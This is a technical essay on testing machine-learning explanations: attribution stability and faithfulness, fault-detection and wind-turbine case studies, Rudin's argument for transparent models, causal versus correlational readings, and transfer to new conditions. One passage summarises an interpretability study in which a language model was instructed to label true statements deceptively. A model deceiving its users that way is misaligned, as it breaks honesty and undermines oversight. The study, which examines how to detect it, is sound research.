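The double bars stand for the size of a difference. A low value means a stable explanation. Testers cannot try every nearby input, so they sample many and take the largest ratio found, which may be lower than the true maximum. They also need to put the inputs on a common scale, since a change of one volt cannot otherwise be compared with a change of one amp. The distance r should reflect a real quantity, such as the sensors' measurement error.

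A stable explanation can still be wrong. Many attribution methods produce values that sum to the difference between the model's output for an input and its output for a baseline. If the output changes between x and x′, the sum of the attributions must therefore change by the same amount. Suppose a classifier's output jumps from 0.1 to 0.9 when one sensor reading moves by 0.01. The changes in the attributions must then add up to at least 0.8, which is 80 times the change in the input. If a method gives nearly the same attributions for both readings, it is wrong about at least one of them.

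A stable explanation of an unstable model is unfaithful because it hides the instability. A method that returned the same explanation for every input would be perfectly stable. Testers should therefore calculate the ratio of the change in the model's output to the change in its input, |f(x) − f(x′)| / ‖x − x′‖, and report it next to the same ratio for the explanation. If the model's ratio is high, the model needs fixing before anyone tries to stabilise its explanations.

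The opposite case, an unstable explanation of a steady model, has several possible causes. Some methods rely on random sampling and give different results for the same input, which Dembinsky and colleagues call a lack of consistency, as distinct from instability. Running the method several times on one input will reveal this. The model may also compute the same output in different ways. Averaging an explanation over nearby inputs makes it more stable, and Sarpong and Commey report a proof that, under certain conditions, this does not increase infidelity. However, the averaged explanation describes the model's behaviour around x more than at x.

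People also use "stable" for an explanation that survives retraining. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved in *The Attribution Impossibility* that a faithful ranking of inputs sometimes can't be stable in this sense. When two inputs are closely correlated, training can produce equally good models that rank them in opposite orders. No single ranking can match both models unless it declares a tie. The paper's example is a credit model that uses income and debt-to-income ratio. Across 20 training runs on the same data, SHAP may rank income first in about half and the debt ratio first in the rest.

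Caraker and colleagues found this kind of instability in 68% of the 77 public data sets they surveyed. Averaging the attributions of at least 25 models reduced reversals to below 1%, but produced ties in the ranking. If a bank uses only one of those models, the averaged ranking also may not be faithful to it.

### A worked example with Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payment among players who earned it together. In machine learning the inputs are the players and the output is the payment. The calculation starts from the baseline and adds the inputs one at a time, recording how much each one changes the output. It then averages over every possible order. For a model with n inputs, the value for input i is:

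φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of inputs that excludes i. f(S) is the output when only the inputs in S are present, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The fraction is the share of orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

Shapley values are the only method that has all four properties listed in *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025): efficiency, missingness, symmetry and linearity. Efficiency means that the values sum to the total change in output. Missingness means that an input that never changes the output gets a value of zero, and symmetry means that inputs that always contribute equally get equal values. Linearity means that the values for a sum of two models are the sums of the values for each model. None of these properties guarantees that a value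 matches the effect of removing the input.

With zero as the baseline, the function f = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) at the point (1, 1) outputs 1 when both inputs are present and 0 otherwise. Whichever input is added first contributes 0, and the second contributes 1. Averaging over the two orders gives each input an attribution of 0.5, and the attributions correctly sum to 1. Yet removing either input lowers the output by 1, twice its attribution.

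These attributions are also stable. If x₁ falls from 1 to 0.9, both values fall from 0.5 to 0.45, and no small change near (1, 1) moves the attributions by more than it moves the inputs. The ranking version of the deletion test finds no fault either, because the inputs tie and the output falls to zero whichever goes first. Only a test of the sizes reveals the problem:

| Attributions for x₁ and x₂ | Predicted drop without x₁ (true drop: 1) | Predicted drop without x₂ (true drop: 1) | Predicted drop without both (true drop: 1) | Mean squared error |
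|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 (Shapley) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.17 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.33 |
| 0.67 and 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.11 |

The last row has the lowest error possible with any two numbers, but it isn't zero because the output depends on the two inputs acting together, which a separate number for each input can't express. The Shapley values correctly divide the credit between the inputs, but they mislead an engineer who reads 0.5 as the loss to expect if one sensor fails.

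Real models show a similar gap. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP values for 116 features inside a language model with the effects of strengthening or weakening those features. The correlation for how much a feature mattered was only 0.26 in one version of the test and 0.28 in another. SHAP values and measured effects were not significantly correlated in either version on whether a feature pushed the output up or down.

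### Checking scores of 1.00 and 0.998

In *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework*, Nanduri, Hussain and Bui (2026) trained one network to detect faults in a power system from three currents and three voltages, and another to predict buildings' energy use. For the fault detector, they report a SHAP fidelity of 1.00 and a stability of 0.998. They conclude that the explanations are faithful and suitable for safety-critical monitoring.

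They calculated fidelity like this, where φ₀ is the average output:

Fidelity = 1 − (mean squared difference between f(x) and φ₀ + Σφᵢ) / (variance of f(x))

The score measures only whether the attributions sum to the output. Shapley values do so by definition, so 1.00 mainly confirms that the software estimated them without much numerical error. Sarpong and Commey note that methods with this property pass such a test "trivially". In the worked example, attributions of 37 and −36 would pass as perfectly as the two attributions of 0.5, because both pairs have the same sum.

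Two of the study's cases show the weakness. In a record that the network classified correctly, the six attributions sum to −0.45, which lowers the average output of 0.445 to about zero, meaning no fault. They also sum to −0.45 in a record that the network got wrong, where it must have missed a fault. The sums match the network's output equally well in both cases. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), an audit of Shapley-based methods, avoids this confusion by using "fidelity" for how well attributions reconstruct an output and measuring faithfulness separately, by deleting and inserting inputs.

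Stability has a different formula, where x′ is a slightly altered copy of x:

Stability = 1 − (average of ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖) / (average of ‖φ(x)‖)

A score of 0.998 means that the attributions changed by an average of 0.2% of their usual size. If one explanation in 500 changed by its full size and the others stayed the same, the score would still be 0.998. The formula also doesn't divide by the size of the input change, and Nanduri and colleagues don't state how much they altered the inputs. With small enough alterations, almost any explanation that varies smoothly would score close to 1.

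Their building results are more informative because they come from running the same test on two models. The network's explanations scored 0.719 for stability, while those of a random forest, which combines many decision trees, scored 0.982. The researchers attribute the network's low score partly to small variations in building type. But a building can't become slightly more residential, so any alteration of that kind tested inputs that no real building could have. The network explained only 67% of the variation in energy use even though its SHAP fidelity was 0.998, so the fidelity score is badly misleading as a measure of the model's reliability.

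A deletion test would reveal more about the fault detector, provided the replacement values are realistic. The current in phase A was the most important input on average. In a healthy three-phase system the three currents add up to roughly zero, so replacing one with zero may itself look like a fault. Replacing all three with currents from a real, healthy record would be better.

### What a turbine-blade network relied on

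*Towards Interpretable Damage Detection Based on Aerodynamic Pressure Measurements* (Franz, Duthé and colleagues, 2026) reports a more thorough set of tests. Wind turbine operators would like to detect damage from the air pressure on a blade's surface, which cheap sensors can measure. The researchers mounted an airfoil, a short section shaped like a blade, on a flexible aluminium beam in a wind tunnel and used a motor to make it vibrate.

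The experiment covered six states: an undamaged beam, an undamaged beam with an added weight, and beams with saw cuts through 12.5%, 25%, 37.5% and 50% of their width. It tested each state three times at every combination of two wind speeds, two vibration frequencies and two angles of attack (the angle between the airfoil and the wind). Of the 40 pressure sensors, 37 worked, each recording 100 times a second.

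For each angle, they trained a convolutional network, which looks for local patterns, to identify the state from 1.5 seconds of data. They trained on two runs of each combination and tested on the third, rotating so that each run was the test once. Keeping whole runs apart was important because overlapping pieces of one run are nearly identical. Average accuracy was 91.6% at 0° and 89.2% at 8°, compared with 16.7% for guessing.

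The individual results behind the averages vary widely. At 0°, the three were 82.6%, 98.5% and 93.7%. The network that scored 82.6% had correctly classified 1,067 of 1,068 validation samples, which Franz and colleagues had taken from the training runs and held out. If those samples overlapped in time with the training samples, that would explain why the network scored so much higher in validation than in the test. Even the test runs came from the same rig under the same conditions, so they can't show how the network would perform on a real turbine.

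To find out what the networks used, the researchers applied integrated gradients, an attribution method that follows a straight line from a baseline b to the actual input x. At each step it measures how sensitive the output F is to each part of the input. For part i, here one sensor at one moment, the attribution is:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [ ∂F(b + γ(x − b)) / ∂xᵢ ] dγ

The fraction γ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. This study approximates the integral with a sum over 200 steps. Like Shapley values, the attributions sum to F(x) − F(b). In the worked example they are also 0.5 and 0.5, because the output is flat for the first half of the line and rises only in the second.

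The method can give credit only for differences between the input and the baseline, so the choice of baseline determines what it can find. Franz and colleagues used three:

- **All zeros.** This stands for still air, so the attributions cover the whole signal.
- **Variation only.** They subtracted each sensor's mean and kept its changes over time. The input and baseline then differ only in the means, which get all the credit.
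- **Means only.** They replaced each sensor's signal with its mean. Only the changes over time can get credit.

With the first two baselines, sensors near the leading edge of the airfoil, especially numbers 14 to 16, had the largest attributions. With the means as the baseline, attributions were much smaller, with sums per sensor mostly between −0.5 and 0.5, compared with about −2 to 2 for the first two baselines. This suggested that changes over time mattered little, but the evidence was limited because the researchers closely inspected only a small number of attribution maps and included only samples that the networks had classified correctly.

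They then ran what amounts to a deletion test. They gave the original networks the baselines as inputs and measured accuracy. Finally, they trained new networks on the reduced data:

| Input | Original network, 0° | Original network, 8° | New network, 0° | New network, 8° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full signal | 91.6% | 89.2% | – | – |
| Sensor means only | 50.4% | 62.0% | 86.5% | 83.7% |
| Variation over time only | 16.7% | 16.7% | 47.4% | 34.8% |

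A new network trained on variation over time alone reached 47.4% accuracy at 0° and 34.8% at 8°, so the variation does contain information about the damage. The original networks did no better than guessing without the means, but they had not been trained on such signals and may have failed because the input was unfamiliar. A new network trained on the means alone came within about five points of the original network's accuracy, so the original's fall from 91.6% to 50.4% when given only the means understates how much information they contain.

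However, the new networks are evidence about the data, not the original networks. The one trained on means had a different, simpler design. Its 86.5% shows how much information the means contain, but the original network may have used less of it. An engineer deciding whether to trust the original network should give more weight to the 50.4%, although that figure combines dependence on the missing information with the effect of strange input. The 86.5% is more useful for deciding what to measure on the next turbine.

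The researchers think the means shift because a weaker beam bends and twists further, but they have not established whether this explains the whole shift. A saw cut can't be undone, so they probably recorded each crack length in turn, in which case slow sensor drift could also have produced different means for different states. The attributions can't distinguish these causes. They also don't show how the network distinguishes crack lengths. Sensor 14 often had large negative attributions, which means it counted against the correct answer, and the researchers have no physical explanation for this. The scores for variation over time may be low partly because the network's design was not good at extracting that variation.

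### How researchers evaluate explanations now

Most evaluations are less thorough. Dembinsky and colleagues also divided the measures in their review into 41 groups by method and counted the publications that proposed a measure in each. The largest group, with 119 publications, contains measures that compare explanations with known answers, which are often marks that people made on an image or text. Deletion tests and similar methods had 75, tests of stability under small changes to the input had 19, and tests that retrain the model had 10.

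Comparing an explanation with what people marked as important is a weak test of faithfulness, because the model may use different evidence than a person would. If a network identifies boats by the water around them, a faithful heat map will highlight the water and score badly against marks that cover only the boat. A more useful test has researchers plant the evidence themselves, so that they know what the explanation should show. Sarpong and Commey describe such a test for text classifiers, in which researchers plant a word that gives away the answer, confirm that the model relies on it, and check whether the explanation ranks it near the top.

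Few measures have a threshold for a good score, so a faithfulness of 0.8 is hard to interpret by itself. Dembinsky and colleagues recommend comparing it with the score of a random explanation. They also advise using several measures with different reasonable settings, and prioritizing faithfulness when in doubt. Using only one measure is risky because the explanation method that ranks highest on one is often lowest on another, as Sarpong and Commey report.

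Explanation methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median correlation between the methods' rankings was below 0.5. Schuster and Boge (2025) argue in *How can we trust opaque systems?* that several methods can also agree on a wrong explanation, so each method has to produce consistent results on its own before agreement between them can be trusted.

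### Rudin's case for transparent models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that organisations should avoid these difficulties by using models that people can understand directly. If a post-hoc explanation matched a model perfectly, it would be equivalent to the model and could replace it. Any other explanation must be wrong in some cases. One that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in one case in ten, and the user can't tell which cases those are.

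Even an explanation that reproduces a model's outputs may give the wrong reasons for them. Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica approximated it with a simple model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a model that uses only those two could produce the same pattern. Heat maps have a related limitation, since they show which parts of an image affected a network's output but not how the network used them. In one of Rudin's examples, the map for "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the map for "transverse flute".

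Rudin also denies that transparent models are generally less accurate. A list of three rules based on age and past offences predicts reoffending about as well as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain an error. Rudin also worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, using cable records from as far back as the 1890s. On a fixed data set, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. Understanding the results helped the team correct the data and discard false assumptions, which improved performance much more than changing the algorithm did.

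An explanation can be incomplete without being wrong, so Rudin's claim that explanations must be wrong is too strong. Schuster and Boge describe a trade-off in which the most faithful explanation is a complete description of the model, which nobody could follow, and anything simpler leaves details out. But a simple statement such as "removing this sensor lowers the output by 1" can be exactly true without describing the rest of the network. Rudin's objection works best against simple models presented as stand-ins for the whole network, and against attributions that people read too much into.

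Another reply is that testing can partly replace understanding. Schuster and Boge mention this argument but see no clear way to judge when the tests are numerous and varied enough. Scorzato would require less interpretability where someone checks each output independently, as in drug discovery or predictive maintenance. Such checks catch false alarms better than missed faults, because inspectors examine only the blades that a network flags. For safety-critical systems that act in real time, Scorzato largely sides with Rudin and regards interpretability as a precondition for judging reliability.

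Researchers still disagree about whether interpretability reduces accuracy. Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition*, report that surveys of the field commonly list a trade-off between performance and transparency as a challenge. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning: Fundamental Principles and 10 Grand Challenges*, say there is no scientific evidence for a general trade-off. They concede that neural networks have an advantage on raw data such as images and sound, but argue that researchers can build interpretable networks for those too. They also accept that interpretable models can be much harder to build and, like Doshi-Velez and Kim, that low-stakes uses probably don't need them.

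The energy study fits their view of tabular data, in which each input is a meaningful quantity. A random forest detected faults with 99.7% accuracy, compared with 99.0% for the network. But a random forest isn't transparent either, and Nanduri and colleagues didn't try a model that is.

Correlated inputs are also a problem for transparent models. Caraker and colleagues show that the lasso, a method for building short linear models, may give one of two correlated inputs all the weight and the other none. Anyone can read the resulting model correctly, but retraining it may switch which input gets the weight.

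The turbine data would allow a direct test of Rudin's advice. Raw data such as pressure signals favours deep learning, but most of the useful information here was in 37 means, which fit in one row of a table. An engineer could train a short decision tree or rule list on those means, using the same test runs. If its accuracy came close to 91.6%, there would be little reason to keep the original network and explain it afterwards. If it fell far short, the engineer would at least know how much accuracy they would lose by using a transparent model on this rig.

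## How to tell a cause from a correlation in an explanation

An explanation can describe a model faithfully and still mislead someone who acts on it. In the wind-tunnel study, the networks relied most on pressure sensors near the leading edge, but the damage was a saw cut in the beam that held the airfoil. A crew that used the attributions to decide what to repair would have worked on the wrong part.

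The word "cause" has two senses here. An input causes a model's output if changing that input alone would change the output. A condition causes an event in the world, such as a burst pipe, if changing the condition would change whether the event happens. Engineers can test for the first kind of cause by altering the input and running the model again. Testing for the second kind requires someone to alter the real-world condition or make assumptions about what would happen if they did.

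*Neural Network Attributions* (2019) distinguishes causation within the network from causation in the data. Its method treats the network as a causal system and estimates how much setting one input to a chosen value changes the output on average. The method does not address whether one thing in the data causes another.

Other papers mix up the senses. Sarpong and Commey found three kinds of statement in published applied work that no standard attribution method supports without strong extra assumptions: that a feature caused the prediction, that raising it by one unit would change the prediction by the amount of its attribution, and that it matters more than another feature for the underlying phenomenon. Only the third is about the world, but the first two can also be false. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves that a positive attribution does not, in general, mean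 that raising the input would raise the output. For example, the model f(x) = 2x − x² outputs 0.75 at x = 1.5. With a baseline of zero, the input therefore gets an attribution of 0.75, but raising x to 1.6 lowers the output to 0.64.

### Three levels of causal claim

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted causal questions into three levels, each needing stronger evidence than the last. Let X be whether a water company inspects a pipe, and Y whether the pipe fails within a year.

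- **Association, P(Y | X = x).** How often do inspected pipes fail? Records of inspections and failures are enough to answer this.
- **Intervention, P(Y | do(X = x)).** How often would pipes fail if the company inspected all of them? The "do" means that someone sets X instead of just observing it. The answer needs an experiment, or records plus assumptions about what else affects inspections and failures.
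- **Counterfactual, Yₓ(u).** Would one particular pipe, u, which failed without an inspection, have survived with one? Nobody can observe the same pipe both ways, so the answer also needs a model of how inspection affects individual pipes.

### A worked example: do inspections protect pipes?

Suppose a company has 200 weak pipes and 800 sound ones. Inspectors visit 80% of the weak pipes and 10% of the sound ones. Without an inspection, 10% of weak pipes and 1% of sound pipes fail each year. Inspection cuts each rate by 40%, because crews fix some of the problems they find.

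| Group | Pipes | Yearly failure rate | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, inspected | 160 | 6% | 9.6 |
| Sound, inspected | 80 | 0.6% | 0.48 |
| Weak, not inspected | 40 | 10% | 4 |
| Sound, not inspected | 720 | 1% | 7.2 |

The 240 inspected pipes have 10.08 expected failures, a rate of 4.2%. The other 760 have 11.2, a rate of about 1.5%. Inspection protects every group, but inspected pipes still fail almost three times as often because inspectors mostly visit weak pipes. Pipe condition is a confounder, something that affects both the supposed cause and the outcome.

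Suppose a network predicts failures from the inspection record alone. Its best prediction is 4.2% for an inspected pipe and 1.5% for any other, with an average of 2.1%, so the attribution for inspection is +2.1 percentage points for an inspected pipe. The attribution is faithful to the model, since changing the input to "not inspected" lowers the model's output. But a manager who read it as advice might cancel the inspections. The model would then predict 3.5 failures a year among those 240 pipes, when there would be 16.8.

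To recover the true effect, an analyst compares weak pipes with weak pipes and sound pipes with sound pipes, then weights the results by how common each condition is in the whole network. With C for condition, the formula is:

P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ P(Y | X = x, C = c) × P(C = c), summed over each condition c

If the company inspected every pipe, the failure rate would be 0.2 × 6% + 0.8 × 0.6% = 1.68%. If it inspected none, the rate would be 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 1% = 2.8%. The correct estimate is therefore that inspection lowers the failure rate by 40%.

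This comparison requires a record of pipe condition. The rates would still be 4.2% and 1.5% if all the pipes were identical and inspectors damaged the ones they opened. More records of the same kind would not help, because they would be the same under either explanation.

Controlling for a substitute for condition may not be enough either. Suppose the company knows only each pipe's age, and that 80% of weak pipes and 20% of sound pipes are old, whether or not anyone inspects them. Among old pipes, 5.4% of the inspected ones would fail, compared with 2.6% of the others. Among newer pipes, the rates would be 2.4% and 1.1%. Inspection still looks harmful in both groups, so an analyst who controlled for age would still reach the wrong conclusion and be more confident in it.

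A trial would solve the problem, because randomly choosing which pipes to inspect breaks the link between a pipe's condition and whether it is inspected. But the company would need about 2,700 pipes in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 2.8% and 1.68% at the usual 5% significance level.

Even a perfect trial would not answer the counterfactual question. Among every 100 weak pipes, it would show 10 failures without inspection and 6 with it. Inspection might save four of those ten pipes and harm none, or it might save all ten and break six others. To say that a particular pipe would have survived, an engineer has to rule out the second possibility using other information, such as what inspectors do to a pipe.

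### Why adding the confounder may not fix the attribution

A better network would also have pipe condition as an input. The attribution for inspection could still be positive or negative, depending on how the software calculates it. Calculating Shapley values requires predictions with some inputs missing, and there are two common ways to fill in the missing values. The interventional method draws them from all the pipes, while the observational method draws them only from pipes that match on the known inputs.

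For a weak, inspected pipe, the network correctly predicts a 6% risk. The interventional method attributes −1.7 points of this to inspection, while the observational method attributes +0.6, because inspected pipes are more likely to be weak. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that neither method is better in general. The interventional method is true to the model, which suits explaining a credit decision, while the observational method is true to the data, which suits looking for biological patterns.

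The negative value here has the right sign for a decision about inspections, but only because the network includes the confounder and predicts accurately. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Janzing and colleagues showing that some attributions can be read causally if the model approximates the average outcome for each set of inputs fairly well and the user has correctly specified what causes what. The user has to get that causal knowledge from a source other than the attribution method.

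Important causes can also get small attributions. *FADO* (2026) compares SHAP importance with true effects in five small simulated systems. In one, a feature has low SHAP importance, but changing it has a large effect on the outcome. For example, water pressure might burst pipes by widening cracks. A model that predicts bursts from both pressure and crack width might then rely little on pressure, even though lowering it would prevent bursts.

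FADO is a network trained on simulated data sets with known effects to estimate the effects in a new data set. It may help suggest what to test. However, its only input is the data, so if condition were missing from the data, it would have to produce the same estimate whether inspections were protective or damaging.

### The argument for causal support

Similar problems arise when researchers explain a network by its activations, the numbers its layers compute to produce an output. In February 2026, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues argued in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that findings about activations often fail on new inputs because the evidence supports only a weaker claim than the one made. They want researchers to state the exact quantity they are estimating, the interventions it involves, and the other explanations that would fit the same evidence.

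Researchers studying a language model that refuses harmful requests may find that a probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations of one layer, predicts refusals accurately. This shows that the layer contains information about refusal, but not that the model uses it, because an earlier layer could affect both the activations and the refusal. To claim that the model uses this information or that it controls refusals, researchers have to change the activations and measure the effect on refusals. Common ways to do this are ablation, which removes part of the activations, and activation patching, which replaces them with activations from another input.

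Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too strong for raw activations, since an engineer can change one activation and rerun the same prompt with the same random seed. Their claim is more convincing for concepts such as honesty, because nobody knows exactly which activations to change and which to hold fixed.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) shows why interventions matter. The researchers told the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to label factual statements "True" or "False" deceptively, and studied a probe that decodes truth from the model's activations. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as combinations of simpler features (here 16,384). The 100 features most aligned with the probe and the 100 to which the output was most sensitive had only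 12 in common.

Removing features that the probe relied on and the output was also sensitive to flipped up to 27% of the answers, compared with about 6% for features that only the probe relied on and 1% for random ones. Some difference was likely, because the researchers had picked the shared features partly for the output's sensitivity to them. The difference was smaller, 12.2% against 8.5%, when they chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other. Still, the probe's weights were a poor guide to what drove the answers. Removing the shared features also did not make the model honest. In one test of 800 statements, it changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way.

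### What identifiability adds

A quantity is identifiable if the available evidence, together with stated assumptions, allows only one value. The effect of inspection on failure isn't identifiable from records of inspections and failures alone, but it is if condition is also recorded and is the only confounder.

Interventions don't guarantee identifiability. If patching one group of components changes a behaviour, that group can control the behaviour, but another group might control it equally well. Researchers who call the first group "the mechanism" have not ruled this out. Similarly, different sets of sparse autoencoder features can reconstruct the same activations about equally well. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) cites an experiment in which about a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were missing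 from a smaller one trained on the same data.

Identifiability is useful in practice because it shows what data to collect. Suppose every cheerful text in a data set is about sport and every gloomy one is about politics. No method can determine from those texts alone whether a feature represents mood or topic. Joshi and colleagues point to autoencoders that provably recover separate concepts, apart from their order and scale, if the data contain enough independent variation. A researcher would know to add gloomy texts about sport before relying on the feature.

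Both groups also checked how researchers write about their results. Joshi and colleagues used a language model to rate 186 claims from 50 papers, and judged that 53.5% could imply stronger evidence than the method provides. That figure depends heavily on how they interpret ordinary verbs such as "encodes", which their coding rules treat as a counterfactual claim but their checklist for researchers treats as an association. A rerun with the same model and a fixed prompt gave 41.9%. They stress that the study measures wording, not whether the findings are correct.

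In Lin and Liu's smaller audit, one coder searched the main text of ten papers and found no section on identification assumptions, though six papers discussed the assumptions in part. Their larger review also found no such section in any of 30 papers, but it is weaker evidence because its coders read only abstracts and basic details, which could hardly reveal one.

### Objections and experiments

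Some researchers, including Neel Nanda and colleagues, judge interpretability by whether it helps with well-chosen practical tasks. On this view, if a probe catches harmful requests, it doesn't matter whether the model uses the same features as the probe. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a practice task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would work there but fail in real use. That is fair, but a team can also get some of that assurance by testing the probe under many realistic conditions, without identifying any mechanism.

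Causal abstraction is a way to show that a network implements a simpler algorithm by matching the algorithm's variables to parts of the network and intervening on both. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under reasonable assumptions, researchers can match any network to any algorithm if they allow arbitrarily complex mappings. Successful interventions would then be no evidence that the network implements the algorithm. Most researchers avoid this problem by allowing only linear mappings, but their causal evidence then depends on the assumption that networks store information linearly. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), there are exceptions in small networks, but nobody had found a causal variable stored non-linearly in a pretrained large language model.

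Two experiments come close to testing whether causal evidence generalises better. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025), Huang, Tao and colleagues tried to predict when the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer correctly. They located activations that carry a key intermediate result, such as whether a price falls within a given range. For each new question, they copied those activations into runs on questions the model had answered correctly. If the answers changed as the intermediate result implied, they predicted the model would get the new question right.

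The researchers scored each method by the chance that it would rank a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. When they changed the currency format in the price task, the causal method scored 0.86, while the model's own confidence and a standard probe both scored 0.63. The causal method was the best on 8 of 10 altered tasks. On unaltered questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, it did no better than the model's confidence. The researchers think this is because they understood little about how the model answers such varied questions.

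In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) adapted the approach to models that judge whether their own code is correct. They trained predictors on one programming language to tell whether those judgements could be trusted, then tested them on another. For Qwen3-Coder, both causal methods scored 0.73, compared with 0.67 for a standard probe. For gpt-oss, neither was significantly better than the best non-causal method. Transferring between sets of coding problems was harder than transferring between languages. In one direction, every trained method for Qwen3-Coder scored below 0.5.

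Campos and colleagues found that activations that control a model's output do not necessarily help predict its errors. In some layers of gpt-oss, swapping the chosen activations produced the intended judgement more than 90% of the time, yet those activations predicted mistakes no better than random activations. A model may use the same internal signal whether its judgement is right or wrong. Causal evidence seems to help findings generalise in some cases, but they still need to be tested under new conditions.

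### A test procedure

The following steps work for a claim about a model or about the world, though the interventions differ.

1. **State the intervention.** "Inspection matters" is too vague to test. "Inspecting every pipe once a year would reduce yearly failures" names an action, an outcome and a group of pipes. For tests on a network's internals, Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, similarly requires the tester to state which inputs and which interventions the result averages over.
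2. **Write down the prediction.** The network that knows only about inspections predicts that cancelling them would prevent about 6.5 failures a year among the inspected pipes. The tester should also state what result would count against the claim.
3. **List the confounders.** These are things that might affect both the action and the outcome, including any that nobody recorded. People who know the pipes and the inspectors' habits are the best source. The list should leave out consequences of the action, such as repairs made after an inspection, because holding those constant would hide part of the benefit.
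4. **Intervene or simulate.** For a claim about the model, change the input or activations and run it again, using realistic values. For a claim about the world, run a trial. A company that can't leave weak pipes uninspected could randomise the order of inspections and compare pipes before crews have reached them all. If a trial is impossible, adjust for the recorded confounders or use a simulator. A simulator contains its designers' beliefs about causes, so agreement with it is weaker evidence than a trial.
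5. **Compare the result with the prediction.** In the example, cancelling inspections would cause about 6.7 extra failures, so the causal reading of the attribution fails. The comparison needs a margin of error. Asiaee's method gives intervals that remain valid when testers watch the results and stop early.
6. **Vary the assumptions.** Lin and Liu ask researchers to test at least one assumption and explain how the conclusion would change if it were false. For the pipes, an analyst could calculate how strongly an unrecorded condition would have to affect inspections and failures to reverse the result.

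### When a correlation is enough

A correlation is enough for an alarm that only has to identify which pipes are likely to fail under current practice. Inspected pipes fail more often, so a company can use that fact to keep spare parts near the riskiest pipes without knowing the reason. The turbine networks could likewise raise an alarm based on pressure at the leading edge, even though the damage was elsewhere.

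Choosing a repair requires evidence about its effect. A high predicted risk doesn't show that replacing a joint, lowering the pressure or inspecting more often would reduce that risk. The choice of which pipes to inspect first also depends on how much an inspection would lower each pipe's risk. In the example, an inspection lowers a weak pipe's risk by 4 percentage points and a sound pipe's by 0.4, so it makes sense to start with the pipes at highest risk. If the weakest pipes were beyond repair, inspecting them first would be a waste.

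An alarm can also stop working when people change what they do, as would have happened with the pneumonia model. If the water company started choosing pipes for inspection at random, inspected pipes would fail at 1.7% and the others at 2.8%. An alarm based on the old records would then rank the two groups in the wrong order.

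## How to test whether a model will work somewhere new

A pipe alarm that fails when the company changes its inspection policy lacks transferability. People use "transferability" for four different abilities, and each needs its own test.

Working somewhere new most often means coping with distribution shift, a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. This can happen when a hospital buys a new scanner, for example, or when a bridge goes through an unusually cold winter. Engineers can test how a model handles the shift in advance if they can get data from the new conditions.

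A model may also have to work under conditions that its own use has changed. Lipton mentions crime forecasts that help decide where police patrol. More patrols in a neighbourhood can lead to more recorded crime there, which seems to confirm the forecast. Data from before the model was in use can't contain this effect, so testing for it requires a trial or an explicit assumption about how people will respond.

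Resistance to manipulation needs a separate test, in which someone deliberately tries to fool the model. Borrowers can game a credit score, and changes too small for a person to see can fool an image classifier.

Engineers also use "transfer" to mean reusing learned knowledge on another problem. *Potential, Challenges and Future Directions for Deep Learning* (Fink, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes transfer learning as retraining a network on a similar task, which typically takes much less data and computing power than training from scratch. A network that is an excellent starting point for monitoring a new pump might still fail there without retraining.

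### Why a good test score hid the danger in the pneumonia model

The pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as low risk came from a project in the mid-1990s. The project trained several kinds of model to predict which patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate. On one data set, they had a 0.86 chance of ranking a patient who died as higher risk than one who survived, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

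The warning came from a less accurate model that learned if-then rules, one of which linked a history of asthma to lower risk. Caruana recalls in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a 2017 talk, that the project's doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor but thought the pattern was probably real. More aggressive treatment protected these patients, who usually went straight to intensive care.

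The test set could not reveal the problem because its patients had received the same care. A model that gave asthmatic patients a low risk was correct about them, which improved its score, so correcting the model could have lowered it. The score measured how well the model predicted deaths under usual care, but the decision to admit someone depends on what would happen without that care.

In the slides *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) calls such a model good for health insurers but says it needs repair before anyone uses it for treatment decisions. An insurer wants to predict outcomes under the care patients normally get, so the same model can work for insurance and still be dangerous for choosing treatment.

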